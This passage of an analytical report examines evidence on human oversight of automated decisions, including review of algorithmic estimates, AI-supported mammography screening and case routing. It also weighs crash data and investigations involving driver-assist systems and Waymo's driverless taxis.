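Letting people change a machine's answer may make them more willing to use it without making the answer better. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes a 2021 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which 292 ETH Zurich students used short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a maths test. For help, the students could choose estimates from other people or from a statistical model. The researchers picked human estimates that nearly matched the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

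The students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged. When they could adjust the estimate, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions.

The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall, although the drop was not statistically significant when the model's estimates were considered separately. More worryingly, the students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and they changed them by less when they did. An institution that relies on reviewers to catch serious errors needs them to adjust the estimates with large errors more often and by more.

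The students had only a short profile to work from, so they had little to help them recognise a bad estimate. A teacher who had taught the student for a year might do better. But the experiment suggests that how comfortable people feel with human oversight may not show how well it works.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Some reviewers notice when the machine is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score for how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years.

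In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is good evidence because the errors were real and the staff weren't expecting a test. Even Green (2022), who is generally sceptical of reviewers, accepts in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the staff were able to override many of the tool's errors.

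The screeners may have succeeded because they also knew what the caller had said, so a low score beside an alarming account could look suspicious. This fits the radiology study, in which clinical history improved diagnoses but the AI's reading of the same X-ray did not.

The Allegheny result shows that the screeners caught a real share of the tool's errors. It is less informative about how many correct scores they overrode, so it doesn't establish that they did better than the tool would have done alone. It also shows that full automation would have let a software fault directly affect decisions about families.

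### Giving some cases more attention

An institution can use the machine to decide which cases people should review more closely, instead of having them review every case in the same way. The largest test of this idea is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

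In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans.

Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, an increase of about 29%, according to Sánchez's review. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

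Because a system can find more cancers and still miss others, the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the trial had set out to do.

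Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, with 82 in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other. The numbers are correct, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for an improvement in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

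MASAI is strong evidence that institutions can save human labour without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence for strict case routing, because at least one radiologist read every scan and the AI decided none alone. The AI's marks on the scans may also have helped radiologists find some of the extra cancers, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of routing. The trial also had no group screened by the AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

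A study led by Karin Dembrower in Stockholm comes closer to that comparison. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed about as well as two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the study's radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. A scan whose AI score passed a preset limit went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Keeping the readings separate prevents a radiologist from counting the AI's evidence twice.

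### Why routing can work, and what it needs

Routing asks less of a person than supervision does. A supervisor has to notice which of the machine's decisions are wrong. Under routing, she only has to decide the cases she receives better than the machine would have. Let the machine keep a share *q* of the cases and make errors at rate *k* on them, and let the person make errors at rate *h* on the rest. The total error rate is:

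*qk* + (1 − *q*)*h*

Routing cases to a person produces fewer errors than using the machine alone whenever the person's error rate on those cases, *h*, is lower than the machine's would have been, *s*. The person can therefore help even if she is worse than the machine on average.

Whether human review reduces errors then depends on which cases people review. Suppose a machine would get 50 of 1,000 scans wrong on its own. It decides the 800 in which it is most confident and sends the other 200 to a radiologist, who gets 10% of them wrong. For simplicity, her error rate is the same whichever 200 scans she receives.

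| How well confidence sorts the scans | Machine's errors in the 800 it keeps | Errors it would have made in the other 200 | Radiologist's errors in those 200 | Total wrong with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 8 | 42 | 20 | 28 |
| Partly | 24 | 26 | 20 | 44 |
| Not at all | 40 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

Routing nearly halves the errors when the sorting is good, but when the sorting is useless, routing is worse than letting the machine decide everything, because the radiologist reads scans the machine would have handled better. The machine is equally accurate in all three rows, so testing its accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

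Good sorting should also help reviewers stay vigilant, because errors are more common among the cases they see. In the first row, the machine would have misread about one in five of the scans that reach the radiologist. If she supervised all 1,000 scans, the proportion would be one in 20.

The machine's confidence scores have to rank cases correctly, so that its errors are concentrated among the cases with the lowest scores. If the institution wants to limit the error rate among the cases left to the machine, the scores also have to be calibrated, meaning that the machine is right about 99% of the time when its confidence score is 99%. Both properties have to hold when the patients or equipment change, and they may not. Sánchez cites a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that did poorly when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed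 sepsis and one who didn't, it gave the first a higher risk score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial mammography AI on past scans. The older version, which MASAI used, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. The update made the AI better at flagging cancers that radiologists were already finding, but no better at flagging the ones they had missed.

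Some of those missed cancers may have been invisible at the time of the scan, so no score could have detected them. But if the machine had cleared every scan below the top score, no person would have looked at more than half of the interval cancers, whereas in MASAI one radiologist still would have. An institution that removes that last reader can't learn about the machine's confident mistakes from the cases it sends to people, because those mistakes are among the cases the machine keeps. It needs to have people check a random sample of the kept cases and to track what happens later.

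Few studies have directly compared routing with other designs. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected divided the parts of a task between people and AI in advance. The average effect in those three was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, so the true effect could be a loss or a large gain.

### Should institutions have to prove that review works?

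Governments often rely on human review without this kind of evidence. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies ask. London police officers who used live facial recognition, for example, believed about three times as many of its matches as were correct.

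Green also objects that a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable and then takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who bought and deployed the system bore more responsibility than the officers who used it.

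He proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most or all of the decisions. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases people should also decide alone, unless good research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

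Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to rely on human review would have to test it. He suggests starting with experiments on members of the public, then testing the officials who will do the work, and monitoring them once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to adopt surveillance technology.

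This burden of proof is sensible, but the default is open to challenge. When evidence is missing, Green would usually leave people to decide alone, which may be the worst available option. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people alone did considerably worse than people with AI. An agency that couldn't afford a trial might therefore keep making avoidable mistakes. Green answers that early experiments with members of the public are quick. But they can also mislead, because reviewing the same machine can improve or worsen decisions depending on how well the reviewers know the task.

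Green's test could also be too easy to pass. Green wants evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that people can oversee it. But people usually decide better with AI advice than without it, even when their changes make the machine's answers worse. A fair test of a reviewer must also include the machine working alone, because Green's default comparison is only with unaided people.

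An experiment before launch also can't reproduce months of correct outputs followed by one serious failure, or the fear of blame that Albright thinks may influence judges. Green's requirement for continued monitoring partly answers this objection. But monitoring depends on good outcome data, and the bail study shows how hard it can be to find out what would have happened to the people an official turned down.

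Finally, institutions may have reasons other than accuracy to keep a human reviewer. Someone facing detention may want a person to hear her case, even if this won't make the decision more accurate. Green shares some of this concern, so he wants people to make the decisions that need ethical judgement. But a reviewer who signs off a screen of scores gives the defendant little of what she wanted. An institution that keeps a reviewer for the sake of dignity should give the reviewer time to listen, and it still needs some other protection against the machine's errors.

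## What has happened when drivers supervise automated cars?

Drivers have supervised Level 2 systems on public roads for more than a decade, so researchers can study crash records as well as experiments. They mostly compare cars with such a system to similar cars without one.

### Crash rates with and without Level 2

In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a US research body, compared insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with different features (summarised by its sister institute in IIHS, 2024). Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further benefit. BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, brought no significant benefit beyond that of the car's other safety features.

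Claims data could easily fail to show a benefit, though, because they include many low-speed collisions on roads where few drivers would switch such a system on, and they don't record the type of road.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore looked at the same models in police crash reports from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only the crashes that a Level 2 system might prevent, those in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. She looked first at motorways and similar roads, where drivers mostly use these systems, and then at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The table compares Rogues with ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only the matching crash-avoidance feature.

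| Type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure | 25% lower | 31% lower |

On motorways, cars with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer of these crashes. The difference was larger on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and where its lane centring works only behind another vehicle, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference.

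Headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, and their lane-departure rate on motorways in the dark was 43% lower. Buyers who paid for the option may also have been more careful drivers.

The pattern in the table could also arise because Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. If owners of ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, her method would understate the benefit there and overstate it on slow roads.

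For BMWs, the lane-departure rate on motorways was 11% lower with the Level 2 system, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 17% higher.

Neither study had data on whether the system was on when a car crashed. This matters because many owners rarely use these systems. In a field test that Cicchino cites, drivers used Volvo's system for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. Suppose a system prevents a fifth of the relevant crashes while it is on, and drivers use it for a fifth of their miles. If crashes are spread evenly over those miles, the overall rate falls by only 4%, far too little for a study of this size to detect. Such a study also could not detect the 4% rise if the system instead caused a fifth more crashes while it was on.

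Nobody has therefore demonstrated an added benefit from these systems, though this doesn't show that they do harm. The cars were early designs, and current systems may be better or may lead drivers to pay less attention.

Evidence on hands-free systems is similarly inconclusive. Cicchino reports that a study of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorways. Another study found less hard braking with Super Cruise on than with the driver in control under similar conditions. But several studies have found that drivers look away from the road more often and for longer when a Level 2 system is on.

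### A paid supervisor in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person at the wheel was a trained employee, who might be expected to supervise better than an ordinary owner. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash.

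The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded its earlier data on her path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited another second before acting because Uber had added a delay to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

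These choices left the supervisor to deal with emergencies, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

The investigators gave the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety management. The company had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the video of operators. Uber responded to the crash by installing equipment to detect inattentive operators (Canellas and Haga, 2020, *Unsafe At Any Level*).

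Canellas and Haga argue that Level 2 gives drivers a similar job. They compare it to joining a two-person team in which only your teammate has the instructions. At some point, without notice, you will have to finish the work yourself, and any failure will be your fault. The comparison is a little unfair, since a driver knows how to drive and can see the road, but it captures her uncertainty about when she will have to take over.

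### Two stationary cars and a hands-free system

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and a camera checks that they are watching the road. In 2024, two Ford SUVs using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes.

One night in San Antonio, a Ford travelling at nearly 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, and neither the Ford nor its driver braked. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the car had twice alerted the driver to watch the road about half a minute before the crash. According to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, he was looking for a charging station, and another driver had avoided the Honda.

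The Philadelphia driver was drunk, using her phone and doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. It is hard to draw conclusions about BlueCruise from this crash, because she might have crashed sooner without it, but she might also have looked at her phone less if she had been steering. The NTSB attributed her failure to respond mainly to alcohol impairment.

The investigators still found faults in the system itself. Its camera missed glances away from the road, according to *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026). Ford replied that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That may be true, but a system can work as intended and still be a poor match for the person supervising it. CBT News reports that the NTSB believes even an updated version of BlueCruise wouldn't have prevented the crashes.

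### The investigations of Tesla

Tesla's two Level 2 systems, Autopilot and the later Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, have attracted far more scrutiny. FSD also handles city streets. Despite its name, it requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 crashes at scenes with stopped emergency vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that Tesla recalled about 2.03 million US cars in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls did too little to prevent misuse, although the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The recall's software update added more prominent alerts, extra checks and a temporary ban from Autosteer, the steering feature, for drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention. In April 2024 NHTSA began examining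 whether the update was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed.

Two later investigations concern FSD. One began in October 2025, after reports that cars had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that NHTSA was looking at 62 complaints by December, up from 58 in October. In its defence, Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that they must be ready to intervene. Regulators say many of the drivers reported getting no warning before the car behaved erratically.

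The other investigation, which began in October 2024, is examining whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has obscured its cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD either didn't recognise common conditions that impaired its view or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In some, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

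Norman had a similar worry about the autopilot that hid a failing engine until the autopilot reached its limit. A driver who can see fog may not realise that it is impairing the car's automation, especially if the car is still steering smoothly. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA told Tesla that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to avoid the hazard. NHTSA also asked for material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relying on cameras alone.

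NHTSA moved this investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million cars. In August the agency was still waiting for some of Tesla's answers (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

Reports of crashes have continued. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public record. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson,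 2026) reported further deaths from federal records, which were also redacted.

A report that the system was engaged doesn't show that it caused the crash. A Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, but the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

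Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars also can't show whether FSD is more dangerous than driving without it. That would require crash rates with and without the system. NHTSA's investigators are looking for a defect that Tesla should fix, and a few similar crashes can be enough to identify one.

### Tesla's own crash statistics

Tesla publishes crash rates, and they show its cars travelling much farther between crashes with Autopilot on. The main objection is that drivers tend to use Autopilot on the safest roads. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of the miles that Americans drove in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. An ordinary car driven on interstates would therefore go about 2.6 times as far per crash as the average for all roads. A system that had no effect on safety would still appear to prevent crashes if people used it only on interstates.

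Cicchino cites a study by Noah Goodall that adjusted Tesla's figures for motorway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. This objection applies less to FSD, which people also use in cities, but even there they may switch it off when traffic or weather gets difficult.

The number of crashes also depends on how recently the system must have been on for a crash to count. If FSD hands control back a second before impact, the crash won't appear in a count that requires the system to be on at impact. For its visibility investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the preceding 15 seconds. NHTSA also believes Tesla's count may omit some crashes, because the company described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying them consistently.

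Even perfect figures would measure the driver and the car together. If the driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the trip counts as safe driving with FSD on. Such figures could show whether supervised FSD is safe, but not whether the car would be safe without the driver. Tesla has said that Autopilot is safer than unassisted driving "when used properly by an attentive driver", a condition the sleeping drivers don't meet.

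NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, including manual driving. If the agency could match those miles to crashes on the same kinds of road, it could make a much fairer comparison than Tesla's. Other makers' crashes may be missing from the data. Skores notes that no federal rule requires Level 2 systems to record data in a crash. The NTSB wants new cars with these systems to notify their makers automatically after a serious crash.

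### Level 3 and the ten-second handover

Mercedes's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that reached US customers in 2023, let drivers take their eyes off the road in certain motorway conditions. When the system signalled the driver to take over, she had ten seconds to do so. If she didn't, it braked to a stop in its lane and switched on the hazard lights.

Ten seconds is long compared with the one or two that Norman feared drivers would get. It is also hard for the manufacturer to guarantee, because the car must either predict ten seconds ahead that it will reach its limits or handle the situation until the driver is ready. In that time the car travels nearly 600 feet at 40 mph and nearly 1,200 feet at 81 mph, so a system that works only in slow traffic is much easier to build.

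Experiments suggest that most people can take the wheel within ten seconds, although driving well again takes longer. In a simulator study, *Take over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with less warning reacted faster but handled the situation worse, and some may have taken the wheel without checking the mirror.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, and were typically slower when they had been reading. The slowest would have missed Mercedes's deadline, but the drivers were under no time pressure and might have responded faster to an alarm. The researchers found a similar pattern of takeover times among 12 drivers on a real motorway.

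Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers in a simulator could need up to about 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Measuring takeover time only until drivers' hands reach the wheel therefore underestimates how long they need to regain control. A ten-second handover seems reasonable in a traffic jam, where the car can stop if the handover fails. I would worry more about a driver who has been reading emails at motorway speed, and about the traffic behind her if the car stops in its lane.

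### Why carmakers withdrew Level 3

Level 3 has had little chance to build up a crash record. In the US, Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and it cost $2,500 a year, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes paused it in January 2026. WardsAuto reports that the company had reconsidered the system's value to customers and the difficulty of getting approval state by state. Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph.

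In February, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reported that BMW planned to drop its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series. The system worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), cost €6,000 and needed expensive laser sensors.

Meanwhile, Chinese carmakers were testing Level 3 on public roads under tight restrictions. TechInsights' *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026) describes these trials as preparation for Level 4 rather than a commercial launch. It says high costs, weak demand and possible liability for crashes put off carmakers elsewhere.

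None of these reasons is evidence that Level 3 was unsafe. A feature that works only in slow motorway traffic can be safe but not worth €6,000. The withdrawals are evidence against the idea that carmakers will move smoothly from Level 2 through Level 3 to Level 4, since BMW and Mercedes have gone back to improving Level 2.

BMW has replaced a system that let drivers look away in slow traffic with a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) but requires drivers to watch the road throughout. The new system isn't obviously safer, since the car they must monitor can be travelling more than twice as fast.

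### Can better design keep drivers attentive?

The most common remedy is a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head. This is better than checking whether her hands are on the wheel, since she can hold the wheel while reading a text message. But a camera can only detect where she is looking. She can stare at the road while thinking about something else, which is the problem Mackworth found in his clock experiment.

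Cameras also fail in more ordinary ways. Tesla's manual says that driver monitoring won't work if the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Digital Trends cites reports that owners have fooled it with dolls' heads and that a congressman collected 43 videos of sleeping drivers. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a Democratic lawmaker called on regulators to deal with such misuse.

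Cars would be safer if Level 2 didn't start when the car can't detect the driver's eyes. This would annoy people who wear sunglasses, and some would drive manually instead. That seems acceptable, since nobody has shown that Level 2 makes driving safer.

An alert also has to come early enough for the driver to act, and the driver has to take it seriously. At 75 mph, a car travels more than 300 feet during a three-second glance at a screen. The San Antonio driver received two alerts and still hit the Honda. Drivers may also learn to respond just enough to stop the alert and then look away again.

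Lockouts, which bar a driver from the system after repeated warnings, at least give her a reason to change her behaviour. Tesla's recall strengthened this penalty. Crashes continued in cars with the update, but there might have been more without lockouts. To test whether lockouts work, a carmaker could give otherwise identical cars different lockout rules and compare how often their drivers look away. The car should also be able to slow down and stop safely if the driver is asleep, because locking her out later won't prevent an immediate crash.

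A more ambitious approach is to give the driver something to do. BMW's new system can suggest a lane change and wait for her to confirm it with a glance. This is a small step towards the collaboration that Norman wanted, and it should at least make her check the traffic around her. But in both BlueCruise crashes, the driver needed to brake for something in her own lane, and a long stretch without lane changes would leave her with nothing to do. More frequent confirmations might train her to glance without checking the traffic.

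The remedy with the best evidence is to have the person drive and the machine monitor for mistakes. In Cicchino's study, collision warning with automatic emergency braking cut Rogues' rear-end crashes on motorways by 49%. The driver doesn't need to attend to the system until something goes wrong, and boredom doesn't affect its monitoring. Emergency braking can work poorly at high speeds, and it failed to stop either of the Fords, but there is still a good case for requiring it to stay on whenever a Level 2 system is driving. According to CBT News, Ford let drivers turn it off while using BlueCruise.

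## Are cars safer once the driver is removed?

Alphabet's Waymo has run Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat since 2020, first in Phoenix and later in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities. The best independent comparison with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas.

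### Which crashes count

Companies that operate driverless cars have to report their crashes to NHTSA, and until June 2025 they had to report almost any contact. Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Comparing raw counts would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

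Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, and removing them left 977 separate incidents. They then dropped about a quarter of these because the car wasn't on a public road, a person was driving it, or the incident was something most people wouldn't call a crash, such as running over small debris. They also dropped two reports too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

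Three researchers read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the company name on the car and the cost of its exposed sensors. A crash counted if an airbag had deployed, but probably didn't if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did. They kept the 80 crashes they rated as reportable and the 79 they rated as "maybe", for a total of 159 (22% of the original set).

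Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with no human driver on board. The company's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same urban areas. The driverless rate was 60% to 75% lower (95% confidence interval).

The researchers' judgment of which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. They counted 64 reportable Waymo crashes, and Waymo would have needed about 203 to match the human rate. They set aside 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor, so they would have had to misjudge 139 of them, or 45%, for the two rates to be equal. That seems unlikely, especially as real drivers fail to report many crashes that a reasonable person would.

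The types of crash also fit the overall result. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, although cars that brake cautiously and unpredictably might be expected to be hit more often. The confidence interval for the 40% figure just includes no difference. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes.

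### Four cities

| City | Driverless Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result means very little, because with one crash fewer Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

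The San Francisco result is harder to interpret. It is based on only 25 crashes, so the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The human crash rate used for comparison also covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. If dense city streets have more crashes per mile than the suburbs, the study understates Waymo's advantage.

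In Phoenix, the human crash rate may instead be overstated, because Arizona requires drivers to report crashes that cause $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

Weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives an average of 3.84 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is still 67% lower, so driving more in the easier cities doesn't explain its overall result.

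### What the comparison leaves out

The study's data end in 2024. By June 2026 Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles, so more than four-fifths of their driving came after that, with newer software and in more cities.

Waymo didn't carry passengers on freeways during those years, so the researchers removed freeways from the human figures too. That makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out the 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes that happened on freeways. On other roads, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo probably did more of its driving on slow streets, but nobody publishes the mileage needed to adjust for this.

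Empty cars make it harder to compare injury rates. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, but 31 of its 64 cars were empty. Of the crashes involving empty Waymos, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving Waymos with passengers. Empty cars can still injure people in other vehicles or on foot, so the lack of passengers explains only part of the difference between Waymo's rate and the human rate.

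Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive without passengers. But with a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers', they would have to drive more than three miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of crashes rose.

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right baseline for asking whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but a driverless car could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than humans doesn't by itself make a driverless service "safe".

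IIHS did the analysis independently but relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash accounts, many of which were partly redacted. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company. Crash counts alone can mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company had also put many more cars on the road. The newspaper's later article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) says its own analysis showed that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

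### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers have published similar results in peer-reviewed journals. Their study of the first 7.1 million driverless miles found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

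Waymo's latest figures run to June 2026 and cover only surface streets. The company claims 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The last figure corresponds to about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected under the human benchmark. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside a Waymo, so the airbag result is a useful check on whether injury crashes are lower only because some of the cars are empty.

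Waymo makes two adjustments that raise the human crash rate it uses as a benchmark. It assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark puts human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's puts them at 1.27. The gap is large even allowing for different years, areas and definitions. Waymo's cars have a rate of 0.67 there, about a tenth of the human rate by Waymo's benchmark and about half by IIHS's, so the size of their advantage depends on which benchmark is more accurate.

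Insurance claims offer another check, since they don't depend on anyone calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

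### Why deaths are hard to compare

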